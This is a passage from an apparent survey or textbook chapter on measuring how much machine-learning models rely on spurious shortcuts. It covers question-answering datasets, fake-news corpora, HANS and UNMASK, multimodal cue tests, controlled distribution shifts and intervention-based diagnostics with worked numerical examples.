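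That is a fault in any system that has to pass unfamiliar cases to a person, and only inputs from outside the known classes can reveal it. But detecting new classes well does not show that the classifier ignores the background. A detector can flag every zebra by using features that the classifier ignores, while the classifier still calls every cow on sand a camel. An evaluator needs photographs of cows on sand to measure how often the classifier gets them wrong, because that share can't be calculated from the rate of flagged zebras.

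## Question answering and large models: when the test data share the shortcut

Test data from a new source can contain the same shortcut as the training data, because people often build datasets for the same task in similar ways. Question answering is a good place to look for this problem because researchers have already documented several shortcuts that models use there.

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by picking out words from a given passage. Most popular models learned the task from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Researchers usually test whether such a model generalises by evaluating it on another question-answering dataset. They assume that a model that relies on shortcuts from SQuAD will do badly there.

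Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked this assumption with ten models trained only on SQuAD. Five of them were among the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The researchers ranked the ten by accuracy on each of five other datasets, then ranked them again by how much they relied on five known shortcuts:

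- Question-word distance: the answer is close to words from the question.
- Entity match: the answer contains the first entity of the type that the question asks for, such as a person for "who".
- Keyword match: the question and the answer share rare words.
- Shared words: the answer contains some words from the question.
- Answer length: the answer has a particular number of words.

Asked when a company opened its first factory, for example, a model using the second shortcut would give the first date in the passage.

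*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) warns that the other datasets might share the biases of the training data. It measures reliance by dividing the SQuAD validation questions into those a shortcut can answer and those it can't, then taking the relative fall in accuracy from the first set to the second. A model that scores 90% on the first and 81% on the second has a fall of 10%. Averaged over the five shortcuts, the ten models' falls ranged from 3.6% to 7.2%.

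### How well the rankings agree

Štefánik and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of models and count how many pairs are in the same order in both rankings and how many are in opposite orders. Without ties,

τ = (same order − opposite order) / number of pairs.

The value is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models make 45 pairs. Tied pairs count as neither agreement nor disagreement, and a standard correction for them slightly reduces the denominator.

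The table compares each dataset's ranking of the models with their average rank on the five shortcuts. The pair counts are calculated from the published scores. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained a RoBERTa-Large language model on each dataset and measured its average drop on the SQuAD questions.

| Dataset | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite orders | Fall after training on this dataset |
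|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 40 | 4 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 39 | 5 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 38 | 5 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD validation (ID) | 0.70 | 37 | 6 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 27 | 16 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 24 | 20 | 3.22% |

TriviaQA agrees best with the shortcut ranking, but the paper gives its tau as 0.81 in a figure and 0.87 in a table. It also gives two values for AdversarialQA, 0.76 and 0.78. Calculating tau from the published scores gives the lower value in both cases.

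SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are much worse guides to reliance than ordinary validation on SQuAD. An evaluator who chose either as a tougher test would have learned less about these shortcuts than from validation data that resemble the training data. The evidence that the other three datasets are better guides than SQuAD is weaker. TriviaQA matches the reliance ordering on only three more pairs of models than SQuAD does, a difference that could easily change with another ten models.

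Tau describes the whole ranking, but someone choosing a model may care only about which one ranks first. A T5-Large model ranks first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, although its average fall of 4.65% is larger than the 3.61% of the least reliant model, an ELECTRA-Large. Of the five datasets, only SearchQA ranks the ELECTRA model first, even though SearchQA's tau is low.

The average over shortcuts also hides a weakness in the better datasets. Answer length caused by far the largest falls, of 10% to 17%, but accuracy on TriviaQA had a tau of only 0.29 with reliance on answer length. The tau for NaturalQuestions was −0.47, so models that relied more on answer length tended to score higher.

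### Why another dataset can hide a shortcut

A possible explanation comes from the training experiment, in which RoBERTa-Large relied on the SQuAD shortcuts after training on any of the other datasets. Its average fall was about five times as large after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA as after training on SQuAD, and even the models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied significantly on some of the shortcuts. These datasets therefore seem to contain the same associations between shortcut and answer as SQuAD.

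Moving from SQuAD to a test set that shares its shortcut changes P(X), because the passages and questions are different, but the link between S and Y remains. The drop in accuracy due to the shortcut, r(a − a′), is therefore close to zero. If the link is stronger in the new data, the shortcut can even raise a model's score.

This can't be the whole explanation, because training on TriviaQA produced one of the models most reliant on the shortcut, yet TriviaQA agrees best with the shortcut ranking. NaturalQuestions shows the reverse, with a small fall after training and almost no agreement. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between a dataset's quality for training and its quality for evaluation. They suggest that format matters too. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so accuracy on them may mostly measure how well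 a model handles an unfamiliar layout.

A dataset can have a high tau without breaking the shortcuts. SQuAD's own validation questions have the same associations as the training data, yet they reach a tau of 0.70. This may be because larger models both read better and rely less on shortcuts, so almost any reading test will rank them in roughly the right order. It may also be because a shortcut gives some wrong answers even on SQuAD, so a model that reads well and ignores it scores slightly higher there too. As with accuracy on the line, the result depends on which models the researchers compare.

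A weakness of the measure of reliance is that it compares accuracy on different questions. A question whose answer is far from the question words may be harder for any reader, so accuracy could fall even if the model doesn't use a shortcut. The drop is therefore more like a difference between groups, as in Waterbirds, than the effect of changing S while holding C fixed.

The study is also small. It covers ten models, one task in which the answer is always a piece of the passage, and only shortcuts that earlier researchers had found. Štefánik and colleagues started with seven of these shortcuts and kept the five that were significant for most of their models. They could not repeat the comparison on other tasks because too few shortcuts are known for those tasks.

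More difficult test sets don't necessarily reveal reliance on shortcuts. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticised researchers for picking test sets by popularity, which can result in test data very similar to the training data. They recommended datasets whose text is dissimilar and on which models lose the most accuracy, and for SQuAD models they selected AdversarialQA, NewsQA and SearchQA. But accuracy on SearchQA is weak evidence of whether a model relies on the five shortcuts. Dissimilar text and a large fall in accuracy are signs of a difficult covariate shift, and a shortcut can still predict the answers under such a shift.

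### A fake-news corpus that rewards recognising the publisher

A split by date can preserve a shortcut in the same way. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which researchers routinely report accuracy above 98%. All 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Any feature that distinguishes Reuters from those outlets therefore predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to whether an article is true.

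Verma reports most results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label had an F1 of 1.000, because the real and fake articles use different sets of subject labels. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In a careless random split, 19% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training data.

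Removing all of these artefacts made little difference. The F1 of a simple word-frequency classifier fell from 0.9935 to 0.9814, and it was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words. The strongest remaining signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, while "video" and "featured image" suggested a fake one. The spurious feature is the publisher's whole style, so deleting a short list of words can't remove it.

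Verma then tested the best simple classifier and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, under several kinds of shift. In the table, the shares of real articles flagged as fake are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Test data | Share fake | Real flagged, simple classifier | Real flagged, DistilBERT | AUC, simple classifier | AUC, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
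| Random split | 46% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Later articles | 11% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Other topics | 12% | 5.5% | 77% | 0.9872 | 0.9654 |
| LIAR, a different corpus | 44% | 62% | 54% | 0.5617 | 0.5691 |

Splitting data by date is a common way to make a test more realistic, but here testing on later articles revealed almost nothing about reliance on the shortcut. Although the news had changed, the publishers had kept their house styles, so style predicted the label as well as before.

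In the test on other topics, the simple classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Much of that fall came from label shift, because fake articles made up a much smaller share of the test data. When Verma resampled the test articles to restore the original share, F1 was 0.943. The share of real articles flagged as fake also rose from 0.6% to 5.5%, which label shift can't explain because it leaves the recall of each class unchanged. Verma relies instead on a 5.2-point fall in average precision, describing that measure as unaffected by the change in class shares. But precision depends on how common fake articles are, so the figure may overstate the loss.

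DistilBERT did slightly better than the simple classifier on the random split and far worse on other topics, where it labeled 77% of the real articles as fake. Its F1 on validation data from the training topics was 0.9995, so validation did not reveal the problem. Verma concludes that a more capable model exploits the shortcut more efficiently. The split may also have contributed, because the real training articles were all about politics and the real test articles were all world news. A model could have learned to treat any topic other than politics as a sign that an article was fake. Verma acknowledges that the split changes several things at once.

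LIAR is a collection of political statements checked by the website PolitiFact. On its test split of 1,267 statements, neither model was much better than chance at ranking false statements above true ones, and both were less accurate than a rule that always answers "real". This is consistent with the models having learned to recognise publishers. But the statements average 18 words and the news articles 415, so the difference in length may explain some of the drop in performance.

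### Test sets for a named shortcut

When researchers suspect a particular shortcut, they can build test data on which it fails. The best-known example in language research is HANS, a set of sentence pairs published by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen in 2019 and used by Arora and colleagues. In MultiNLI (MNLI), a standard training set for the same task, the second sentence of a pair usually follows from the first when they share many words. The paired sentences in HANS also share their words, but the second follows from the first in only half the pairs. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that relied only on shared words would score 50%.

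*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports scores for two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. After ordinary training on MNLI, BERT scored over 80% on ordinary MNLI examples but about 52% on HANS. RoBERTa scored 74% on HANS. The designers of HANS made shared words useless as a guide to the answer, so, unlike the question-answering datasets, it separates these models by how they handle that specific shortcut.

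A good score on HANS is weak evidence that a model avoids other shortcuts. On CivilComments, where models tend to associate mentions of certain identities with toxicity, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy after ordinary training was 55.7%, about 3 points below BERT's. Testing for every shortcut separately would avoid this problem, but researchers would have to identify each shortcut first.

UNMASK automates that step for text classifiers and then checks whether the model uses what it finds:

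1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. The program looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. If the classifier gives that label more often there than when the pattern is absent, the pattern goes on to the next step.
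4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than 3 points on average.

The first two steps found ten patterns in MNLI, including shared words and negation. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For both models, they didn't confirm the pattern that combines "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplies the odds of a contradiction by about ten. An association in the training data therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on it.

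As a control, to check that the method does not label every predictive word a shortcut, Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to film reviews, where words of praise or criticism predict the label because they express the opinion that the model has to detect. The edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that were common enough to test as shortcuts. However, the edits had to preserve the opinion, so they presumably replaced words of praise or criticism with similar ones. The result therefore shows that the models didn't depend on particular words, but not that they understood the reviews.

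The edits don't always preserve the correct label, though 94 of 100 did in a manual audit. An edit can also change other properties of a sentence, and when several patterns occur together the method removes them all, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured effect as an upper limit for each pattern. The method can't find patterns that don't fit into a line of code, such as a general style. UNMASK would probably have found the word "Reuters" in the news articles, but not the house style that remained after Verma removed the word.

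### Large models with undisclosed training data

All the tests so far start from a known training set, but the developers of most large language and multimodal models (those that process images as well as text) don't publish their training data. An evaluator who doesn't know P(X,Y) can't tell whether a test set is in-distribution or out-of-distribution, or which kind of shift separates it from the training data. The evaluator also doesn't know the association a in the training data, and so can't estimate r from a fall of r(a − a′). If the test set is public, the model may even have trained on it.

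An evaluator can still compare test examples that contain a suspected cue with examples that don't. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) does this for multimodal models. It uses GPT-4 to suggest things that often appear in the same picture as each kind of object, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly they show each suggested cue. The researchers ask the model, in three different wordings, whether it sees the object in the 50 or 100 highest-ranked photographs and in the same number of lowest-ranked ones.

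The test uses photographs that contain the object, where "yes" is correct, and photographs that don't, where "yes" is wrong. The table shows the results for COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object recognised, with cue | Object recognised, without cue | False reports, with cue | False reports, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
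| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Every model's recognition fell when the cue was missing, by about 10 to 20 points, and every model reported absent objects more often when the cue was present. The models are small or older, the newest being a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 from February 2026, so these figures don't show how much current frontier models rely on such cues.

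The method could exaggerate the gaps because Hosseini and colleagues start with 32 candidate cues per object and report the largest gap among those that pass their filters. If a model recognises an object 90% of the time, the gap between two sets of 100 photographs has a standard error of about 4 points. The largest of 20 independent gaps would then average about 8 points even if no cue had any effect. They compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that the cues have a real effect, but selection may still inflate the reported sizes.

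The photographs with and without a cue may also differ in other ways. A fire hydrant in a warehouse might be half hidden behind boxes and so harder to recognise, even for a model that ignores the street. Ravuru and Srivastava raise this objection, saying that SpurLens measures a correlation rather than the cue's causal contribution.

Hosseini and colleagues also removed the parts of each COCO photograph that showed the object, then asked three of the models again whether the object was there. The models answered yes for 35% to 40% of the photographs with the cue and for 15% to 16% of those without it. Because the object was gone, differences in its visibility can't explain the gap. However, the edited photographs are unusual, which may be why the models made so many more false reports than on ordinary ones.

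Warning the models about a spurious cue did not solve the problem. On a dataset with strong cues, the researchers told three models that the most influential cue was not evidence of whether the object was present. The recognition gap narrowed from 10.4 to 9.6 points for Llama-3.2 and widened slightly for the other two.

### Why Waterbirds suits these models poorly

The Waterbirds training set links bird type to background, and the test set breaks that link. In a zero-shot test, a multimodal model answers questions about the test images without having trained on Waterbirds, so any association it has between birds and water comes from other data, and its strength is unknown. Hosseini and colleagues add that the pasted birds look artificial, so a model may make mistakes because the pictures are strange rather than because of the background.

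For these reasons they say that Waterbirds does not challenge multimodal models in a zero-shot test, but their results show large differences between groups. They gave each model a definition of "waterbird" and asked whether the picture contained one.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
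| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

All three models were less accurate on the mismatched background for both kinds of bird. The unfamiliar look of pasted images would not explain this pattern by itself, since the birds on matching backgrounds are pasted too. The comparison within each class is therefore good evidence that the background affects the models' answers. We can't use this test to determine how the shortcut arose or to predict how much harm it will do on natural photographs.

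The shortcut in CelebA seems to depend much more on training with that dataset. Qwen2-VL recognised 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, whereas the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. If a benchmark is built around a shortcut that one training set creates, a model can look robust on it only because it never trained on that set.

### Associations inside the test set

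Evaluators who can't inspect the training data can still inspect the test data, where unwanted associations can distort a score. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied four sets of photographs for measuring gender bias in multimodal models. A typical test asks whether the person in a photograph could become a teacher, and compares how often the model answers yes for men and for women. But the men and women in these photographs appear with different things around them. On one of the sets, a classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture predicted the person's gender correctly 76% of the time.

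The difference in a model's answers may therefore come from the objects or the background rather than the person. When Hirota and colleagues blacked out 10% of the objects, one model's bias score changed by an average of 20%. Slightly blurring the background changed the same model's score by 166% on one dataset. Such percentages can look dramatic when the original score is small, since a 3-point change to a score of 2 points is 150%. Even so, changing the brightness, which had little association with gender in most of the datasets, usually changed the scores by less than 10%. This suggests that the associations in the test photographs affect the scores more than image editing in general does.

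Similar associations occur in tests of reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the same answers as people do. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the preferred answer with a precision of 1.00. In another part of the benchmark, length and formatting were strongly associated with the rejected answers. They didn't test whether any reward model uses these patterns. A model that did would get the affected comparisons right, and its score wouldn't reveal that it had relied on them.

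## Controlled experiments: several shifts at once, and direct changes to the feature

Researchers who assemble the test data themselves can choose the shift and its strength in advance, whereas those who collect it from the world have to work out afterwards what changed.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, used this control to compare 19 methods on six image datasets, training more than 85,000 models. They describe an image by attributes such as shape, colour or hospital. One attribute is the label y, and they vary the training data through another attribute, a. The share of each label is

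p(y) = Σ<sub>a</sub> p(y|a) p(a),

and each of their shifts alters one of the two factors on the right:

- Spurious correlation changes p(y|a), so that most red shapes, say, are hearts.
- Low-data drift, which Yang and colleagues call attribute imbalance, makes p(a) very small for some values.
- Unseen data shift makes p(a) zero for some values, as in attribute generalisation.

The product p(y|a)p(a) is the joint distribution of label and attribute, so these choices cover every possible change in how often each label and attribute occur together. They don't cover changes in how images of red hearts look, because Wiles and colleagues assume that images with the same attributes come from the same distribution everywhere.

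The test set always contains every combination of attributes in equal proportion. Only the training data change, so each shift produces different models. The results therefore compare training methods and don't show how one model responds to several shifts.

No method was best throughout. CycleGAN, which learns to redraw an image with another value of the attribute, such as turning a red heart blue, was the most consistent under spurious correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent under low-data drift. Pretraining also did best on the synthetic datasets under unseen data shift, but other methods beat it on Camelyon's tissue slides and on camera-trap pictures.

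The choice of attribute mattered as much as the kind of shift. On dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the label was colour, but not to unseen colours when the label was shape.

### Several shifts in one training set

In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that real data often shift in more than one way, but most OOD datasets cover only one kind of shift. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined the three shifts of Wiles and colleagues by applying each to a different attribute. For example, background colour might correlate with shape while one object colour is missing altogether.

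The study used five datasets with labelled attributes and built nine training sets with a single shift and 24 with two or three from each. Adding three natural datasets gave 168 pairs of training and test data, on which the study evaluated 26 methods and more than 100,000 models.

Accuracy usually fell as the number of shifts rose, but spurious correlation was an exception. Alone, it lowered accuracy more than low-data drift and unseen data shift combined, and adding either of those lowered accuracy very little further. This comparison is based mainly on dSprites and CelebA, the datasets with enough images to keep the training sets the same size.

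Part of the explanation may be that accuracy had little room to fall when another shift was added. Only 1% of the training images in the spurious correlation condition broke the correlation. On the balanced test set, a model that used only the correlated colour would score 33% on the three shapes of dSprites, which is no better than guessing. The order of difficulty also depends on the strengths that Jeon and colleagues chose for the shifts. If 30% of the training images had broken the correlation instead of 1%, spurious correlation might not have been the hardest shift.

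They also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with the others. This finding and the seemingly contradictory one from Wiles and colleagues can both be true, because a method can beat ordinary training under every shift without being the best under any. The table gives average accuracies.

| Method | Controlled data, from scratch | Controlled data, pretrained | Natural data, from scratch | Natural data, pretrained |
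|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Simple augmentation (4 methods) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| De-biasing (3 methods) | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |

Simple augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. It raised accuracy even when the training data had no shift, so its gains under the three shifts may come from better recognition of the core feature rather than less reliance on the spurious one. On natural data it helped only when combined with pretraining. The de-biasing methods, which specifically target spurious correlation, did worse than the plain network when both started from pretrained weights.

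Jeon and colleagues also tested vision-language models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, without further training. The models averaged 82% on the controlled datasets and 32% on the natural ones. Their scores depended heavily on the wording of the question. Rewording it raised LLaVA-1.5's score on dSprites from 49% to 86%, a difference not caused by a shift in the images.

### How strong a shift to test

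Testing a model at only one strength of shift can mislead, even if the kind of shift is right. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) evaluates digit classifiers trained with ERM and more than 20 domain generalisation methods at ten levels of added noise. The models that did best at one level lost, on average, more than 10% of their accuracy at a level only slightly higher.

Results under strong shifts did not reliably predict results under mild ones either. Training on very noisy digits also improved accuracy on slightly noisy digits, but training on steeply rotated digits could lower accuracy at the mildest rotations, a loss that testing only steep rotations would not have revealed.

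These experiments vary noise, rotation and low light, not the link between a feature and the label. The effect of strength is simpler for that link. Suppose one model relies on the background for 40% of the photographs (r = 0.4), but always recognises the animal when it relies on shape. A second model uses only shape and is right 80% of the time.

| Animals on their usual background | Model with r = 0.4 | Shape-only model |
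|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 64% | 80% |

When the association is 50%, the two models are indistinguishable, and when it is 90%, the model with the shortcut looks better. Over the whole range, that model's accuracy falls by 32 points while the association falls by 80 points. The ratio of these two drops, 32/80 = 0.4, is r.

If the evaluator changes only how many photographs come from each group, the curve is a straight line, because the score is a weighted average of fixed group accuracies. Two well-separated points are enough to determine the line, apart from sampling error. Adding noise changes the photographs themselves, so the curve can bend anywhere and the evaluator has to measure more points.

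### Changing the feature and measuring the output

A more direct test follows the definition of reliance. The evaluator changes S in each example, holds C fixed and records how far the output moves. If f(C,S) is a numerical output, such as the probability of "cow", the average change is

Δ = E|f(C,S′) − f(C,S)|,

where S′ is the new value of the spurious feature. The absolute value stops increases and decreases from cancelling.

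Suppose a model computes the probability of a cow as

0.8 × shape + 0.2 × background,

where shape is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and background is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. A cow gets 1 on grass and 0.8 on sand, while a camel gets 0.2 on grass and 0 on sand. With a threshold of 0.5, the model is right about every photograph, even in the reversed set. Yet swapping the background moves every output by 0.2, so Δ is 0.2. Accuracy can't detect this reliance at any strength of association.

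Accuracy can also stay the same when a model's predictions change. A model that classifies animals only by their background scores 50% on a test set with half of each kind of animal on each background. Swapping every background changes the model's answer for every animal but leaves its accuracy at 50%.

### Silence in recordings of synthetic speech

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) applied such edits to detectors of synthetic speech in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They separate three influences on a recording. Traces of the synthesis itself, such as unnatural phase, are the core feature. By-products of a particular production process, such as the amount of silence, can become shortcuts. Transmission effects, such as those of telephone codecs, alter both real and synthetic speech.

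In their terms, domain shift is typically a change in the transmission effects, and it can worsen the performance of even a model that learned the right features. Shortcut dependence requires that the by-product be associated with the label in the training data and that the model's internal representation still depend on the by-product when the traces of synthesis are held fixed.

Silence met the first condition in ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. To test the second, Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence or noise to the recordings. They reported how much this raised the detection cost, which combines the two kinds of error, relative to the cost on unedited recordings. The table compares a detector trained with ordinary augmentation and one whose augmentation included trimming silence, when silence is added to the start of the synthetic recordings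 only. The last column gives the absolute rise in cost, calculated by multiplying the relative rise by the original cost.

| Detector | Test data | Original cost | Relative rise | Absolute rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 2019 | 0.004 | 63.73 | About 0.25 |
| With silence trimming | 2019 | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 2021 | 0.302 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| With silence trimming | 2021 | 0.442 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

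On the 2019 data, the first detector was about two and a half times as sensitive as the second in absolute terms, although the relative figures make it look 130 times as sensitive. Rubio and colleagues warn about near-zero denominators, yet they conclude that trimming silence fully removed the dependence. A rise of 0.10 doesn't fit that conclusion well, although the cost fell slightly when they added silence to both real and synthetic recordings. The denominator is also largely why the effect seems to disappear in 2021.

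Adding a long silence could also remove the core feature. The detectors take about four seconds of sound, so if they keep the start of a recording, four seconds of leading silence would push out nearly all the speech while also changing S. Silence at the end avoids this, and it still raised the first detector's cost by a factor of more than 40.

Codecs, by contrast, raised the cost by similar relative amounts for both detectors (0.81 and 0.68 in one comparison), which Rubio and colleagues take as a sign of domain shift. This is reasonable support, but a shortcut that both detectors had learned would also harm them equally.

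### Splitting the error into two parts

In speech, nobody can be sure that an edit left the core feature intact. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) uses a task where this can be proved. Its models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will find the lower value of a mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the function's scale without changing that order leaves the algorithms' behaviour the same but changes many of the features the models receive.

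Tanaka and colleagues reran the algorithms on 240 stretched functions. The results were identical, so the prediction target had not changed. But a model's R², the share of the variation in the target that its predictions explain, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model that used only features unaffected by the stretching scored 0.45 both times. The fall must therefore come from the features that the stretching changes. Some of it may reflect feature values that were rare in training, but the R² of a model that ignored those features would not have fallen.

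They also show how reliance enters the error. Let h(C,S) be the model's output and h̄(C) its average over S for a given C, all under the test distribution. Then

h − Y = (h̄ − Y) + (h − h̄).

Squaring and averaging gives

E[(h − Y)²] = E[(h̄ − Y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²] + 2E[(h̄ − Y)(h − h̄)].

Now assume that S and Y are independent given C in the test data. For any fixed C, the average of the product in the last term is then the product of the averages, E[h̄ − Y | C] × E[h − h̄ | C]. The second of these is zero, since h̄ is the average of h. The last term disappears and leaves

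E[(h − Y)²] = E[(h̄ − Y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The part with h̄ − Y is the error of a model that has averaged out S, and the part with h − h̄ is the variation that S causes.

The assumption holds for cows and camels because shape determines the label, so the background adds no information once the shape is known. It fails for the original Colored MNIST, where colour carries information about which labels Arjovsky and colleagues flipped. The last term can then be negative, and relying on colour can reduce the error.

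Even when the assumption holds, the part caused by S is only some of the harm of relying on S. The table breaks down the squared error of the 0.8/0.2 model above. A model that used only shape would have no error in any row.

| Animals on their usual background | Total error | Core part | Part caused by S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0040 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 |
| 50% | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0360 | 0.0324 | 0.0036 |
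| None | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0 |

When every animal is on the wrong background, the background no longer varies among cows or among camels. Averaging over the background S then doesn't remove its effect, so the split assigns the whole error to the core part, although all of it comes from the background. Δ, which is 0.2 in every row, avoids this problem because the evaluator makes S vary.

### Looking for spurious features across environments

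Those tests require a named feature. *From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find candidate features in a trained model, using data from several environments, such as hospitals. For each feature, the researchers replace its values in every other environment with values drawn at random from a reference environment, then calculate the average change in the model's output for each environment. The normalised sensitivity ratio is the variance of these average changes divided by the square of their mean. A ratio of zero means that the model was equally sensitive to the feature in all the environments compared with the reference.

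In a linear model, each change is the size of the feature's weight times the average distance between a value from that environment and one from the reference. The weight cancels in the ratio, so the ratio can flag a spurious feature that the model barely uses, but it can't measure how much the model relies on that feature.

Vlontzos and colleagues prove, under restricted conditions, that the ratio is zero for core features and positive for spurious ones. The data must follow a linear model, and the predictor must be linear with a non-zero weight on each feature. The proof also requires at least three environments, at unequal distances from the reference. Only the averages of the spurious features may shift, while the distribution of the core features stays fixed.

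Those conditions exclude the shift that matters most in the cows and camels example. If the two classes stay equal in size while the association between background and animal changes from 90% to 50% to 10%, half the photographs show grass in all three environments. The background's overall distribution therefore stays the same, and its ratio is zero. Conversely, a change in the share of cows can make the animal's shape look spurious.

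On bike-rental data, the best versions of the method reached a precision of 0.75 among the seven features they ranked as most likely causal. But Vlontzos and colleagues count eight of the 12 features as causal, so a random choice would give an average precision of 0.67. One of the eight, temperature, differed by 6 to 9 degrees between environments, so these data did not meet the condition on core features.

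### When the edit itself causes the change

Cutting a cow out of a photograph taken on grass and pasting it onto sand can change more than the background. The edited image may have hard edges or the wrong shadows, and a model could react to those. A placebo edit controls for this by using the same process to paste the cow onto a different field of grass. If pasting onto sand changes 34% of the model's answers and pasting onto new grass changes 4%, roughly 30 percentage points are due to the kind of background, provided the effects of the editing and the background add.

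Tanaka and colleagues made a similar check by keeping the rescaling step of their procedure but removing the stretching. For two other algorithms, which use the values themselves, rescaling alone changed the target by up to 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 for the full procedure. Much of the apparent effect of stretching therefore came from rescaling.

An edit can also damage the core feature. When Rubio and colleagues removed all frequencies below 2 kHz from real and synthetic speech, every detector performed much worse, including those trained with silence trimming. They concluded that the filter had removed genuine traces of synthesis. For photographs and text, the usual control would be to show the edited versions to people who haven't seen the originals, and discard any that they label differently.

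Human agreement on the label is a minimum requirement, because a camel with half its hump missing may still be obvious to a person but difficult for a model. Evaluators can also ask people how easy each picture was to recognise. Human checks are less useful for synthetic speech, because a listener may not hear the traces that a detector uses.

Finally, an edit tests only the feature that someone thought to change. Natural matched pairs can reveal others. For example, an evaluator could photograph the same cow on grass and later on a sandy track, which would also change the light, the fences and anything else that differs between the two places. If the output changes more between these pictures than between two pictures of the cow on grass, the model relies on something in the surroundings. The pairs don't identify which feature it is, and they can't detect reliance on a watermark that the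 camera adds to every picture. The cow's pose will also vary, so the comparison needs many pairs.

### A factorial test for cows and camels

A factorial design tests every combination of several factors. For cows and camels, the factors could be the association between animal and background (90% or 10% of animals on their usual background), the share of cows (50% or 80%) and the image condition (sharp or blurred), which gives eight test sets.

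Suppose the model relies on the background for 30% of the photographs. When it uses shape, it recognises 100% of sharp cows, 90% of sharp camels, 80% of blurred cows and 70% of blurred camels. The last column shows a model that recognises shapes equally well but uses only shape.

| Image condition | Cows | Usual backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds | Difference | Shape-only model, either background |
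|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 50% | 93.5% | 69.5% | 24 points | 95% |
| Sharp | 80% | 95.6% | 71.6% | 24 points | 98% |
| Blurred | 50% | 79.5% | 55.5% | 24 points | 75% |
| Blurred | 80% | 81.6% | 57.6% | 24 points | 78% |

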